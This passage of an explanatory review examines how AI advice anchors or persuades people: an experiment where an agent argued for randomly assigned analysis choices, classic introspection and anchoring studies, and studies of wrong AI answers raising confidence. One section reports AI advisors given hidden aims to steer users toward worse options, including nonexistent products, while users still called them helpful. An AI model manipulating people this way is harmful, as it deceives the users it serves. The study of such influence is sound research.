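KIberblick points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Late registration can let early results influence the plan, but it could hardly produce a 72-point gap, because the coin flips still determined what each agent favoured.

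### Analysts who already had a view

Some analysts took a side before the agent argued for its own. They switched in 60 percent of cases when the agent favoured the other option and in 6 percent when it agreed with them. The 6 percent is a necessary baseline because people sometimes change their minds during an analysis for reasons unrelated to the AI. After statistical adjustment, Herdağdelen and colleagues estimated that disagreement raised the switching rate by 53 percentage points.

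This result is based on far fewer choices than the 86 percent figure. KIberblick reports that the agent stated its preference first in 77 percent of the 200 decisions, so the analyst could have taken a side first in only about 46. The agent would have disagreed in about half of those. The effect is clearly not zero, but the true switching rate could be well above or below 60 percent.

Analysts who already had a view kept it in 40 percent of the cases where the agent disagreed. If the agent disagreed half the time, these analysts' final answer matched the agent's in about 77 percent of their decisions, compared with 86 percent for all decisions. This would fit the idea that forming a view first offers some protection against anchoring. But nobody assigned the analysts to form a view first, and those who did may have known more about the question or cared more about the answer.

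### The weaker effect on the recommendation

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Among analysts whose agent favoured extending the service to all farms, 54 percent recommended extending it, compared with 36 percent of those whose agent favoured discontinuing it. This 18-point gap is within the margin of error, which is roughly 27 points with about 25 people in each group.

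According to *Studio Anthropic*, an article on the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid, the significance tests used a broader measure of the recommendation that also covered a third possibility, a prolongation. The difference was significant without adjustment (p = 0.037) but not in the main model, which adjusted for some characteristics of the participants (p = 0.069). Both tests were one-sided, so they could detect an effect only in the direction of the agent's preference. Two-sided tests would roughly double both p-values, putting them above the usual threshold of 0.05. The adjusted estimate was 17 points, so the data are compatible with both no direct effect and a large one.

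The researchers also checked whether the agent led people to recommend a policy that did not fit their own estimate. They found a 23-point increase, but this too could be chance (p = 0.110).

The effect was probably weaker because the analysts had a number by this stage. If the estimated gain was 6 percent and the board wanted 3 to 4, the agent had little left to argue about. But the agent had already influenced how they calculated that number. The four earlier coin flips alone correctly predicted 82 percent of the recommendations to extend or discontinue the service, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common recommendation.

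The five coin flips were independent, so the difference between 54 and 36 percent shows only the effect of the last one. An analyst might ignore the agent's opinion on the recommendation and still reach the conclusion that its earlier preferences had made likely. The exact figure of 82 percent is uncertain because it comes from an exploratory analysis of no more than 50 recommendations, but it is easy to see how the earlier flips could affect the recommendation. A choice between two measures of productivity can move an estimate across the board's threshold, and the coin determined most of those choices.

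This matters more than the weak direct effect for an organisation that relies on a person to approve an AI's work. A reviewer who checks only whether the recommendation follows from the estimate would find nothing wrong.

### Anchoring, persuasion and going along

In KIberblick, Patrick Cornelißen connects these results with anchoring. He argues that the agent usually spoke first, when many analysts probably had no opinion yet, and that the discussion then centred on its proposal. The agent's preference counts as an anchor, but the agent also gave reasons, so the experiment can't show how much of the 72-point gap came from anchoring.

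Anchoring occurs when seeing the answer shifts a person's judgment, whether or not any reasons come with it. If the reasons shift the judgment, and would do so even if the person read them in a textbook without knowing what the AI preferred, the person has been persuaded by argument. An analyst might also accept the agent's option just to get on with the work, without forming a judgment. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether their participants were persuaded or just went along with the agent.

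Some of the evidence favours persuasion over anchoring. When the analysts later justified their choices, 77 percent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Their frequent switching also fits persuasion better, because an analyst who had already taken a side should have been anchored to their own answer. They switched much more often than the veterinary radiologists, whose AI gave no reasons and who almost always kept their own answers. However, the radiologists were looking for findings that were either present or absent, while the analysts had no correct answer to defend.

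Repeating an argument is also weaker evidence of persuasion than it seems. Someone who accepted the agent's option without much thought and later had to justify it would naturally repeat the justification they had heard. In 39 percent of the decisions, according to KIberblick, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. They probably did not weigh an argument and find it convincing in all of those cases.

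The agent also seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, so its user heard the best case for yield per hectare and often no case for yield per operating cost. This resembles confirmatory search, except that the agent did the searching instead of the user. An analyst who relied only on what they had heard would reasonably choose the agent's option every time.

Whether that is good reasoning depends on what the analyst should have assumed about the agent. An argument for yield per hectare is evidence for that measure only if the agent would have been less likely to make it, or would have made it less well, had the other measure been better. An agent that can argue equally well for either measure provides no such evidence. The analysts could not have known that a coin flip determined which case they heard. But they were experts in the method and knew that such choices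 usually have arguments on both sides, so they could have asked to hear the case for the other measure.

A further experiment could separate these explanations by varying the recommendation and the arguments independently:

- The agent names the option it prefers and gives no reasons. Any effect would have to come from anchoring, going along or trust in the agent's expertise.
- The agent presents the best arguments for both options and expresses no preference, but a coin flip decides which case comes first. This would measure the effect of order.
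- The agent presents the best arguments for both options and then says which it prefers. If people still followed the preference almost as often, one-sided argument could not explain most of the effect.

If the original 72-point gap fell to 15 points under the last arrangement, the missing arguments would account for most of the gap, and the remedy would be fairly simple.

### Why following the agent was not an error

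Both options were defensible, so no analyst made a mistake by choosing the agent's. TecnoAndroid makes this point against the more alarming readings of the experiment, and rightly says that following a sound argument does not mean giving up one's independence. Studies of overreliance usually count how often people accept wrong advice, which requires a right answer, and Herdağdelen and colleagues deliberately chose decisions that have none. The 86 percent therefore measures the agent's influence, but not how much of that influence was excessive.

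The analysts may also have had good reason to trust the agent in general. The Romanian news agency Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that 3 of the 50 who worked with it made serious methodological errors, as did 6 of another 11 who worked without one. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without. Those 11 chose to work without AI and had less experience on average, so the comparison does not show that the agent prevented errors. Still, an analyst who watches an agent write competent code for an hour will probably take its views on method seriously.

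The problem is what happens when many people use the same agent. Suppose two analysts working alone would each make the four decisions about method as if by coin flip. They would make all four the same way 1 time in 16, or about 6 percent of the time. Now suppose each of them follows the same agent with the same preferences 86 percent of the time. They match on any one decision if both follow it or both don't:

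0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 0.76

The two analyses match on all four decisions about 33 percent of the time (0.76⁴). A board that commissioned both and found that they agreed would probably take this as confirmation, even though much of the agreement came from the agent.

In everyday use, no researcher tells the agent what to favour, but it may still have preferences. KIberblick reports that an agent without an assigned preference chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs. Users of one model would therefore tend to get the same advice. The instructed agents probably argued harder for their options than an ordinary agent would, so the 86 percent figure may not apply to everyday work.

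A model's usual choice may also be worse than the alternative. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, cite the analyst experiment as a reason to examine how well language models set up a problem. They asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code for several prediction tasks, including identifying which children reported to a welfare hotline are at high risk of another report. Some families in the records had been investigated and had received services, which lowered their risk. A predictive model trained on everyone's outcomes would therefore mark children as low-risk partly because their families had received help, and might lead the agency to stop helping similar children.

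Without a hint, none of the six models tested in August 2026 handled this problem correctly in the child-welfare or healthcare tasks. Five newer models handled it correctly in 23 percent of their child-welfare responses and 2 percent of their healthcare responses. When the instructions specified what to estimate, on what assumption and how, the rate rose to 99 to 100 percent. An expert can give such instructions, but only if they think about the question themselves before adopting the agent's approach. Zhang and Coston did not test people, so it is unknown how many experts would catch the mistake.

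### What the analysts said about the agent's influence

After the task, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately. Only 15 percent ever mentioned the agent when explaining those decisions, and 52 percent rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. KIberblick reports that no one suspected the agent's position had been assigned, and that analysts who always followed it were as confident in their recommendation as the others.

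The 15 percent is easy to overinterpret. Someone who has to explain why they chose yield per hectare will normally give a reason for using it, not say where they first heard that reason. A student who learned the same reason from a lecturer would do likewise. When an explanation omits the agent, readers can't detect the agent's influence, which matters to anyone auditing the work, but the analyst may still have been aware of it. Turner concludes, more safely, that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture.

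The ownership ratings are somewhat more informative, because the analysts were asked about the agent directly. Obozrevatel reports that the agent had about as much influence on the analysts who considered the recommendation their own as on those who did not. If people could sense the influence accurately, those who claimed ownership should have followed the agent less. But with only 50 people split into two groups, the study could have missed a substantial difference. The rating was also about the final recommendation, where the agent's direct influence was weakest. An analyst who calculated a gain of 6 percent, compared it with the board's threshold and recommended extending the service could truthfully call this their own conclusion without knowing that a different measure would have reversed it.

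It would be better to ask analysts whether they would have made the same choice if the agent had argued for the other option. The experiment shows that, across the group, at least 72 percent of the choices would have changed. If the analysts' own answers implied 20 percent, that would be strong evidence that they underestimated the agent's influence. Psychologists have several theories of why such introspection might fail, but the ownership ratings can't be used to tell which is right.

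凤凰网 reports that research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably change the size of the effect. But nearly a third of the analysts had at most two years of professional experience, and a sample of 50 could detect only large differences between more and less experienced people.

### Recommendations without arguments

In some experiments, the AI gives a recommendation without reasons, so its arguments can't be what sways people. The closest counterpart to the analyst experiment is a University of Washington hiring study, *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), by Kyra Wilson, Aylin Caliskan and colleagues. They had 528 people choose between job candidates for 16 occupations. The candidates the researchers wanted to compare had equally good résumés, but their names and affinity groups suggested they were White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. A simulated AI recommended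 candidates, and the researchers varied whether it favoured a racial group, which one, and how strongly.

People who worked without the AI, or with one that had no racial preference, chose candidates from the racial groups at equal rates. When the AI favoured a group, people favoured it too, in up to 90 percent of cases. The researchers had set the AI's preference, and the résumés were equally good, so the preference contained no information about who would do the job better.

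That peak of 90 percent is close to the analysts' 86 percent, though no argument came with the recommendations. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the first is the highest rate in a set of conditions and the second is an average. But they suggest that an AI can have a large influence without giving arguments when the options are about equally good. Someone who can't choose between two strong candidates may use the recommendation to break the tie. This seems harmless in any one decision, but if the AI always breaks ties in favour of the same group, the result over many decisions is discrimination.

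Removing the arguments does not isolate anchoring, because people may have followed the AI out of mistaken trust, thinking it had noticed something in the résumés that they had missed. Wilson, Caliskan and colleagues found that, in at least some conditions, the AI still influenced people who considered its recommendations poor or unimportant. This is harder to explain by trust, and resembles the laboratory experiments in which people moved toward advice they knew was useless. But people may have formed or changed their opinion of the recommendations afterwards, so this is weaker evidence of anchoring than if they had been told in advance that the AI chose at random.

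When a question has a right answer, the same influence can cause errors. TecnoAndroid describes research from July 2026 by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions across five experiments. They could always say they didn't know, but seeing the AI's deliberately wrong suggestions made them much less likely to do so. Their accuracy fell to about a third of the level without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

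This shows how much damage wrong suggestions can do, but as in the student-prediction experiments, participants may have had good reason to trust the AI. Many of them probably had no estimate of their own for it to shift. Instead, the suggestion led them to answer when they would otherwise have said "I don't know", and most measures of anchoring would leave out people who give no answer when working alone.

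### Errors that remain without the AI

An older experiment tested whether the influence lasts after the recommendations stop. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute had people classify images in a simulated medical task, either alone or with suggestions from an AI that made a systematic error. The suggestions led people to make the same error, and when those people continued without the AI, they still made it more often than people who had never had its help.

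Most explanations of anchoring would not predict this, because the new images came with no AI answer to adjust from and no number or label on the screen that could come to mind. More likely, people had learned a rule from the AI's suggestions, much as a trainee learns from a supervisor's diagnoses, and kept applying it. This can be sensible if the supervisor is competent. If so, removing the AI does not necessarily restore a person's unaided judgment, and an experiment that measures the baseline after people have worked with the AI could underestimate how much the AI changed their decisions.

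### Advice with a hidden aim

In an experiment that Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026, some AI advisors had a hidden objective of steering people toward a worse option, whereas the analysts' agent had to be honest and argue for a reasonable one. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes how the 233 participants considered ordinary financial or emotional problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with a fight with a friend. They rated four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be the best, before and after consulting an advisor.

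Compared with a neutral advisor, the steering advisors raised the odds that people preferred an inferior option by about 5 to 8 times. The shift was as large as 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios and 20 in the emotional ones. People ended up with worse choices, which the analyst experiment was not designed to show. But the advisors were trying to mislead them, and one kind of inferior option was a product that does not exist, so this is evidence more about manipulation than about anchoring. The shift occurred even though participants had recorded their own ratings first.

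Between 76 and 87 percent of participants still called the steering advisors helpful. In the emotional scenarios, 86.5 percent called one of these advisors helpful, compared with 87.2 percent for the neutral advisor. A company that monitored its advisor through user satisfaction would have seen almost no sign of a problem.

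## Self-reports and confidence: why people do not notice the influence

People who took advice from an AI with a hidden aim still called it helpful, and the analysts in Anthropic's experiment rarely mentioned the agent that had swayed most of their choices. They may have been unable to detect the influence, not thought to look for it, or noticed it and preferred not to say so. The remedy depends on the reason. A reminder could help someone who isn't looking, and an anonymous survey could help someone who is embarrassed to report it. Someone who can't detect the influence needs a record of what they thought before they saw the AI's answer.

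### Nothing to compare the answer with

A pathologist who would have estimated 40 alone says 55 after seeing the AI's estimate of 70. They never made the unaided estimate, so they can only guess what it would have been. If they guess 50, they will conclude that the AI moved them by 5 points when it moved them by 15.

Even people who had formed an earlier view can misremember it. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which Goethals and Reckman asked American high-school students for their opinions on busing children to integrate schools. A week or two later, the students discussed the subject in groups of three who agreed with one another, joined by a fourth student whom the researchers had recruited to argue the opposite side. Most of the students who had supported busing came to oppose it. The researchers then asked the students to recall their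 original opinions and warned that they would check the answers. On average, the former supporters remembered having opposed busing all along, while a control group remembered its opinions accurately. No student said that the discussion had changed their mind.

Anchors can also affect what people believe about their own past. *What have I just done?* reports that anchors shifted people's estimates of their own recent behaviour as much as their estimates of other people's. In a human-first workflow, a pathologist who forms a rough view of a slide, reads the AI's figure and only then writes down an estimate may sincerely report that the estimate was their view from the beginning. A number from a few seconds ago is probably easier to recall than an opinion from two weeks ago, but writing it down before the AI's figure appears removes any doubt about what it was.

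### An influence that feels like one's own reasoning

If an AI's figure works by directing a pathologist's attention to evidence that fits it, the pathologist looks at the slide and finds a lot of tumour cells. The cells are really there, and the pathologist has no way to notice that a different figure would have led them to look at a different part of the tissue. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people making judgments are generally conscious of their conclusions but have little or no direct access to the process that produced them.

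In one experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as naming a detergent. Students who had memorised "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such questions, the word pairs doubled the share of expected answers from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said, for example, that their mother used Tide or that they liked the box.

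The students' reasons may well have been true. About half of those who gave an expected answer would have given it without the word pairs, and a student who thought of Tide could not tell from the thought itself whether the pairs had prompted it. When the researchers asked directly, about a third said that the word pairs had probably affected them. But the number who said so bore little relation to the number affected. For some words nobody reported an influence, and for others the number who reported one was more than twice the researchers' estimate of the number influenced.

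People can also reverse cause and effect. Nisbett and Wilson showed students an interview with a teacher who was either warm or cold, but whose appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both versions. Most of those who saw the cold version found these features irritating. They said the accent and mannerisms had made them dislike the teacher, when their dislike of him had made them find the accent and mannerisms worse. A pathologist could make the same mistake by saying they agree with the AI because the slide looks dense with tumour cells, when it looks dense partly because they have seen the AI's figure.

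### How people explain their own judgments

People readily explain their choices when asked. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people do this by working out what would plausibly cause such a choice, much as an outside observer would. People's answers are correct when the real cause is obvious.

In their best-known example, 52 passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

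People also sometimes report an influence that did not occur. In another experiment, some students watched a film while a power saw ran in the corridor. The noise had no detectable effect on how they rated the film, but 55 percent of them said it had lowered at least one of their ratings. People could therefore be wrong when they say an AI swayed them, as well as when they deny it.

An unpublished study by Borgida, Nisbett and Tversky tested self-reports about anchoring. Sixty students guessed how people had behaved on average in three experiments, and some first learned what one randomly chosen participant had done. This information strongly affected the guesses about some experiments but not others, yet the students reported relying on it moderately in every case. Their reports seem to have reflected how much reliance would be reasonable, and did not match how much they had relied on it.

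An AI's answer is much more conspicuous than the position of the stockings in Nisbett and Wilson's study, and it is an obvious reason to change one's mind. On their account, people should often say that the answer influenced them, and often be right. It is harder for people to judge how much it influenced them. A pathologist who thinks it sensible to take the AI "somewhat" into account will probably report doing so whether the AI's figure moved their estimate by 5 points or 15.

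Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had deliberately chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They also acknowledged that some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish, and that others may have correctly named a more important cause than the one the researchers had varied.

### What a person needs in order to correct a bias

Even a person who suspects an influence may be unable to undo it. *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996) applies four conditions for correcting a bias, which Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke set out in 1994. The person must be aware of the bias, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over their response to correct it.

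The pathologist can easily guess the direction of the AI's influence, because its figure is on the screen, but the size is harder to judge. If they would have estimated 55 on their own but moved to the AI's 70, subtracting 5 points to correct for the influence would leave them 10 points above their unaided judgment, and subtracting 25 would leave them 10 points below it.

Returning to exactly 40 would not be ideal either if the AI's figure deserves some weight. The pathologist therefore needs to know both how far the figure moved their estimate and how far it should have. A number from a wheel of fortune, by contrast, should not move the estimate at all.

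### Five experiments with irrelevant numbers

Wilson and colleagues tested whether a number could influence people's estimates even when nobody asked them to compare the two, and whether people could resist that influence. The participants were University of Virginia students.

The first experiment included 116 students. Those who received a number drew it from a bag, and it was always 1,930. Some compared it with the number of countries in the United Nations, and others with the number of doctors in the local phone book. All the students then estimated the number of countries, which was 159 at the time. Seeing 1,930 raised the estimates of students who knew little about the subject, even if they had compared it only with the number of doctors. It did not influence students who considered themselves knowledgeable.

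In the second experiment, 549 students received an "identification number" between 1,928 and 1,935 and did tasks that varied in how closely they had to look at it. Some only checked the colour of the ink, while others checked whether the number was above 100, or above 1,920 or 1,940. Another group compared it with the number of doctors in the phone book. Everyone then estimated the number of doctors. The average estimate was 221 without an identification number and 755 after the direct comparison. The effects were much smaller in the other groups and tended to grow with the attention the task required.

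In the third experiment, students copied numbers for what they thought was a study of handwriting, then estimated how many current students at the university would get cancer within 40 years. Copying five pages of numbers around 4,500 raised their estimates, but copying one page did not.

In the fourth experiment, the prize for the most accurate answer was dinner for two. For some of the 58 students the prize depended on the question about doctors, and for others on an unrelated question about varieties of rice. The anchoring effect was no smaller when the prize depended on the question about doctors.

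The fifth experiment tested forewarning with 408 students. The researchers told students, either before or after they saw the number, that a number in a person's head can influence later answers, and asked them not to let this happen. Some students were told that a large number would raise their estimates, and others were told, wrongly, that it would lower them. One group gave an estimate, then received the warning and a chance to revise.

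Every group that saw the number still gave higher estimates than the control group, which averaged 219. Students who knew the correct direction before comparing the number with the answer averaged between 487 and 539, and those told the wrong direction averaged 641. The group that could revise lowered its estimates from an initial average of 745, but not by enough. The warnings seem to have had some effect, although the differences between the groups with an anchor were too small to show up in the main test. Students probably adjusted in the direction they had been told, without knowing how far to go. Later tests of forewarning have used AI advice as well as arbitrary numbers.

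### What the participants said about themselves

Wilson and colleagues also asked students how much the number had influenced them, on a scale from 1 (decreased their estimate a great deal) to 9 (increased it a great deal), with 5 meaning no effect. Among those who had seen a number, 79 percent chose 5 in the second experiment and 86 percent did in the third. Yet students who reported no effect gave higher estimates on average than the control group, at 322 compared with 221 in the second experiment and 365 compared with 219 in the fifth.

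Students with higher estimates were somewhat more likely to say that the number had influenced them. They may have inferred this from noticing that their answer was high, rather than from any insight into how they reached it. The students who reported no effect therefore tended to have lower estimates, which would narrow their gap from the control group, so the gap that remained is hard to dismiss. These are group averages, though, and some of the students who reported no effect may have been right.

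In most of the experiments, students thought the number had influenced other people more than themselves. Warning them in advance changed what they believed about others but had no detectable effect on what they believed about themselves. A training course on anchoring could fail in the same way if staff learn that their colleagues are susceptible but not that they are too.

The fourth experiment is an exception to the general denial, as only 5 of the 22 students who saw a number said that it had no effect. All 22 had compared it directly with the number of doctors, which may have made its influence more obvious. But their average ratings stayed close to the middle of the scale, so they either thought the effect was small or disagreed about its direction. People may respond similarly to an AI's answer, since it is also a possible answer to the question. They may know that it influenced them,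 but not how much.

### Whether the results replicate

Anchoring replicates well when people first compare a number with the answer, as in the experiments by Jacowitz and Kahneman. The evidence is much weaker for numbers that people merely come across. Replication Index's *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* re-examines the published studies and rejects such effects. It notes that David Shanks and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2020 from a meta-analysis and new experiments.

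Wilson and colleagues made people copy or inspect the numbers, so this criticism does not apply equally to all five experiments. But it casts doubt on the small effects in the second and third, and so on what they seem to show about awareness. If checking the colour of the ink does not influence an estimate, the students who said the number had no effect were correct. The fifth experiment is better evidence, because everyone who saw a number also compared it with the number of doctors. An AI's answer resembles the stronger anchor in the fifth experiment, since users can hardly avoid comparing it with their own view.

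### Confidence after wrong advice

Anchoring can make people feel more sure of their judgment when an AI has led them astray. Suppose the pathologist and the AI each have a typical error of 10 points, and their errors are unrelated. Their figures should typically differ by about 14 points (the square root of 10² + 10²). An unaided reading of 40 would be 30 points from the AI's 70, more than twice the typical difference and a good reason to look at the slide again. If the AI's figure has already pulled the reading to 50, the difference is 20 points, which is not unusual. The figures are closer only because one has influenced the other, but the pathologist sees the AI's figure as rough confirmation of their own.

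Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) found in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* that wrong AI suggestions made people both less willing to say "I don't know" and more confident. The researchers asked about visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle or the vehicle a character drives, and chose questions that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

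In the first of the five experiments, people without the AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6 percent. The second experiment used recorded answers from the model so that technical failures couldn't affect the result, and all of those answers were wrong. People declined to answer 44 percent of the questions without the AI and 3 percent with it.

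The other three experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, without AI → with AI | Correct, without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional advice, confidence ratings | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
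| | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| Optional advice, payment reminders | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| Automatic advice, payment reminders | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

With no money at stake, people's average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it. People working alone were right 28 percent of the time, so their confidence roughly matched their accuracy, although the scale was not strictly a measure of probability. With the AI, people were right only 10 percent of the time. When money was at stake, average confidence was still higher with the AI, at 73.5 compared with 37.7 without it.

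Answering made money on average only for participants who were more likely to be right than wrong. In the last experiment, paid participants without the AI answered 27 percent of questions correctly and 34 percent incorrectly, losing an average of 0.7 cents per question. Those who saw the AI's answers were right 14 percent of the time and wrong 79 percent of the time, losing an average of 6.5 cents. Paying people made them consult the AI less when they had the choice and improved their accuracy, but they still did far worse than people without the AI.

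Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants did not know that the researchers had selected questions the AI would get wrong. Someone who believes an AI is right three quarters of the time should answer every question and report a confidence of about 75, which is close to what people did. Their confidence may have been a fair estimate of how good AI systems usually are. Even so, a supervisor who asked how sure they were would have learned almost nothing about whether the AI had misled them.

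The fall in accuracy also shows that the AI led people to give wrong answers to questions they would have got right without it. In the experiment with confidence ratings, this happened in at least 18 of every 100 unpaid answers. However, Marcoccia and colleagues did not ask participants how much the AI had influenced them, and someone who requests an answer and copies it presumably knows where it came from. The experiments are therefore better evidence of misplaced confidence than of unnoticed influence.

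### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They describe a person who surrenders as no longer constructing an answer. Anchoring differs in that the person still constructs an answer, but it ends up too close to the AI's.

Shaw and Nave ran three experiments and analysed data from 1,372 people, who answered reasoning questions that each had a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult a version of GPT-4o that had hidden instructions to give either the right answer or the tempting one, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, people without the AI were right 45.8 percent of the time. People with access to the AI were right 71.0 percent of the time when it was instructed to give the right answer and 31.5 percent when it was instructed to give the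 wrong one.

People who consulted the AI followed its wrong answers about 80 percent of the time. That figure exaggerates its influence, because many people would have given the same tempting answer anyway. Across all the questions where the AI was wrong, access to it lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points. People consulted it on about 53 percent of these questions, so if it had no effect on the rest, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the questions where they did, which is still a large effect.

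Average confidence was 65 percent without the AI and 77 percent with it, although about half of the AI's answers were wrong. People who faced more of the questions it got wrong were not reliably less confident. In the third experiment, which measured confidence after each question, people were about equally confident whether the AI was right or wrong. Still, a confidence rating 10 points higher was associated with 22 percent higher odds that the person's answer was right.

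Participants in the third experiment did better when they earned money for right answers and learned after each question whether they had been correct. They rejected 42 percent of the AI's wrong answers they had asked for, compared with 20 percent in the control group. But when the AI was wrong, they were right only 46 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent without the AI.

Wharton Executive Education (2026) summarises Shaw and Nave's theory as saying that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. Their experiments show that people often adopt an AI's answers, but they did not compare the strength of the three influences. Shaw and Nave also suggest that people may not know when or why they have deferred to an AI, though they did not test this. It is plausible for a long conversation, but a participant who opened a chat window to get an answer would probably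 remember doing so.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), Glickman and Sharot reported that people who interacted with a biased AI became more biased themselves, and often did not realise how much it had affected them. This fits the older anchoring experiments, where people could see the anchor but misjudged how much it influenced them.

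### The case against unconscious influence

Some psychologists think the evidence for unnoticed influence is much weaker than it looks. Newell and Shanks reviewed several areas of research in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014) and found little convincing evidence that unconscious factors affect decisions. They argue that many researchers ask people the wrong questions or ask them in the wrong way. A good test of awareness should not be affected by embarrassment or a wish to please the researcher. It should ask about the information that drove the decision, before people forget it, and give them the same cues they had when they decided.

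Newell and Shanks argue that the stocking experiment asked about the wrong information. People usually examine such items from left to right, and if they prefer each new pair whenever it seems no worse than the last, they will end up with the rightmost pair. They are then correct to say that they compared quality, because position only determined the order of comparison. Newell and Shanks liken this to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and chooses the last one. Nobody would say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced the choice. They also cite later research in which people predicted their own responses better than observers could, which contradicts Nisbett and Wilson's claim that self-reports are no better than an outsider's guess.

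In a commentary published alongside Newell and Shanks, a philosopher adds that the stockings were identical, so any reason people gave for preferring one pair had to be wrong. The study therefore tested introspection under poor conditions, and introspection might work well when a person has a real reason to report. This objection also applies to AI experiments with equally good job candidates or equally defensible methods, where people have to choose without a decisive reason. It applies less to the pathologist, who has evidence on the slide.

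Other commentators accepted Newell and Shanks's criticism of the methods but not their conclusion. *Better tests of consciousness are needed* (Ogilvie and Carruthers, 2014) calls the general scepticism about unconscious processes unwarranted. Sher and Winkielman (2014) treat the issue as whether people's thinking can differ from what they can report about it, and argue that Newell and Shanks understate the evidence that it can.

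Wilson and colleagues met some of the standards for a good test by asking about the number directly, soon after the estimate, and keeping the answers anonymous. But in the second experiment, they asked whether *writing down* the number had influenced people. A student could truthfully say no if the influence came from comparing it with the number of doctors. "No effect" might also have meant no effect worth mentioning.

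For AI tools, the strongest part of Newell and Shanks's criticism is the distinction between immediate and more distant causes. A pathologist who says "I based my estimate on the cells I saw" may be right about the immediate cause, even if they noticed those cells because of the AI's figure. It would then be misleading to say that the AI had influenced them unconsciously. But a hospital needs to know whether the estimate would have been different without the AI, and a pathologist can be conscious of every thought they had about a slide without knowing this. The criticism therefore weakens some claims about the unconscious mind more than it weakens the practical worry that AI changes people's judgments without their knowing.

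### Unable to detect, not checking or not admitting

One experiment could largely separate these explanations. Researchers would show pathologists an AI's figure of 70, then pay them for accurately guessing the average estimate of a similar group that never saw it. Suppose that group averages 40. If the paid guesses also average 40, the pathologists can detect the influence, and any who denied it earlier were probably reluctant to admit it or hadn't thought about it. If the guesses average 52 even after a warning and plenty of time, the pathologists can't detect most of the influence.

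Existing evidence is less direct, but it suggests that denial is probably not the main explanation in the laboratory. A student who knew that an identification number had raised their estimate could have lowered the estimate to improve their chance of winning dinner, without admitting anything, yet the prize did not reduce anchoring. The high-school students who misremembered their views on busing also had little reason to lie, since the researchers already had their original answers. Denial may be more common at work, because professionals have more to lose by admitting that they relied on an AI.

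Failure to check explains more, especially when an AI offers a complete answer. Money and feedback doubled the rate at which Shaw and Nave's participants rejected wrong advice, so the participants must have been able to recognise at least some of the errors. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their judgment, not their capacity to use it. That seems right for some of the errors. But their payments were only 10 cents per question and left most of the loss in accuracy in place, so we can't tell from them how much a strongly motivated person could recover.

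Checking an answer is also easier than measuring an influence. Someone can rework a reasoning problem and find that the AI was wrong, but they can't see a slide for the first time again to learn how they would have judged it without the AI. The forewarning experiment is the best evidence that people can't detect the size of an anchor's influence. Some students knew about the effect and its direction and tried to avoid it, but their estimates were still more than twice as high as the control group's. That experiment used an arbitrary number and a question about doctors in a phone book. People have more reason to suspect that an AI's figure influenced them, but they have no better way to tell by how much.

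## Records from AI systems in everyday use

Courts and public agencies that use risk scores record each score and the decision staff then made. These staff have experience, other information about the case and real consequences to worry about, which participants in laboratory experiments often lack. But the records seldom show what the same person would have decided without the score, so agreement between the score and the decision is hard to interpret.

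The National Bureau of Economic Research paper *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* describes American bail judges who went against 12 percent of an algorithm's recommendations to release a defendant and 54 percent of its recommendations to detain one. They therefore released 88 percent of the defendants recommended for release and 54 percent of those recommended for detention, a gap of 34 percentage points. If the recommendations had been assigned at random, as in the experiment with Anthropic's analysts, the gap would measure their influence. But the algorithm recommended detention for defendants with worse records, which the judges could also read. The judges would probably have released fewer of these defendants without any recommendation, and the gap doesn't show how many fewer. Even a large influence might not have been excessive, because 90 percent of the judges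 did worse than the algorithm.

To find out whether a score influenced staff decisions, researchers need a change in the score, or in whether staff saw it, while the cases stay the same. Software faults and the introduction of new tools sometimes come close to creating these conditions.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

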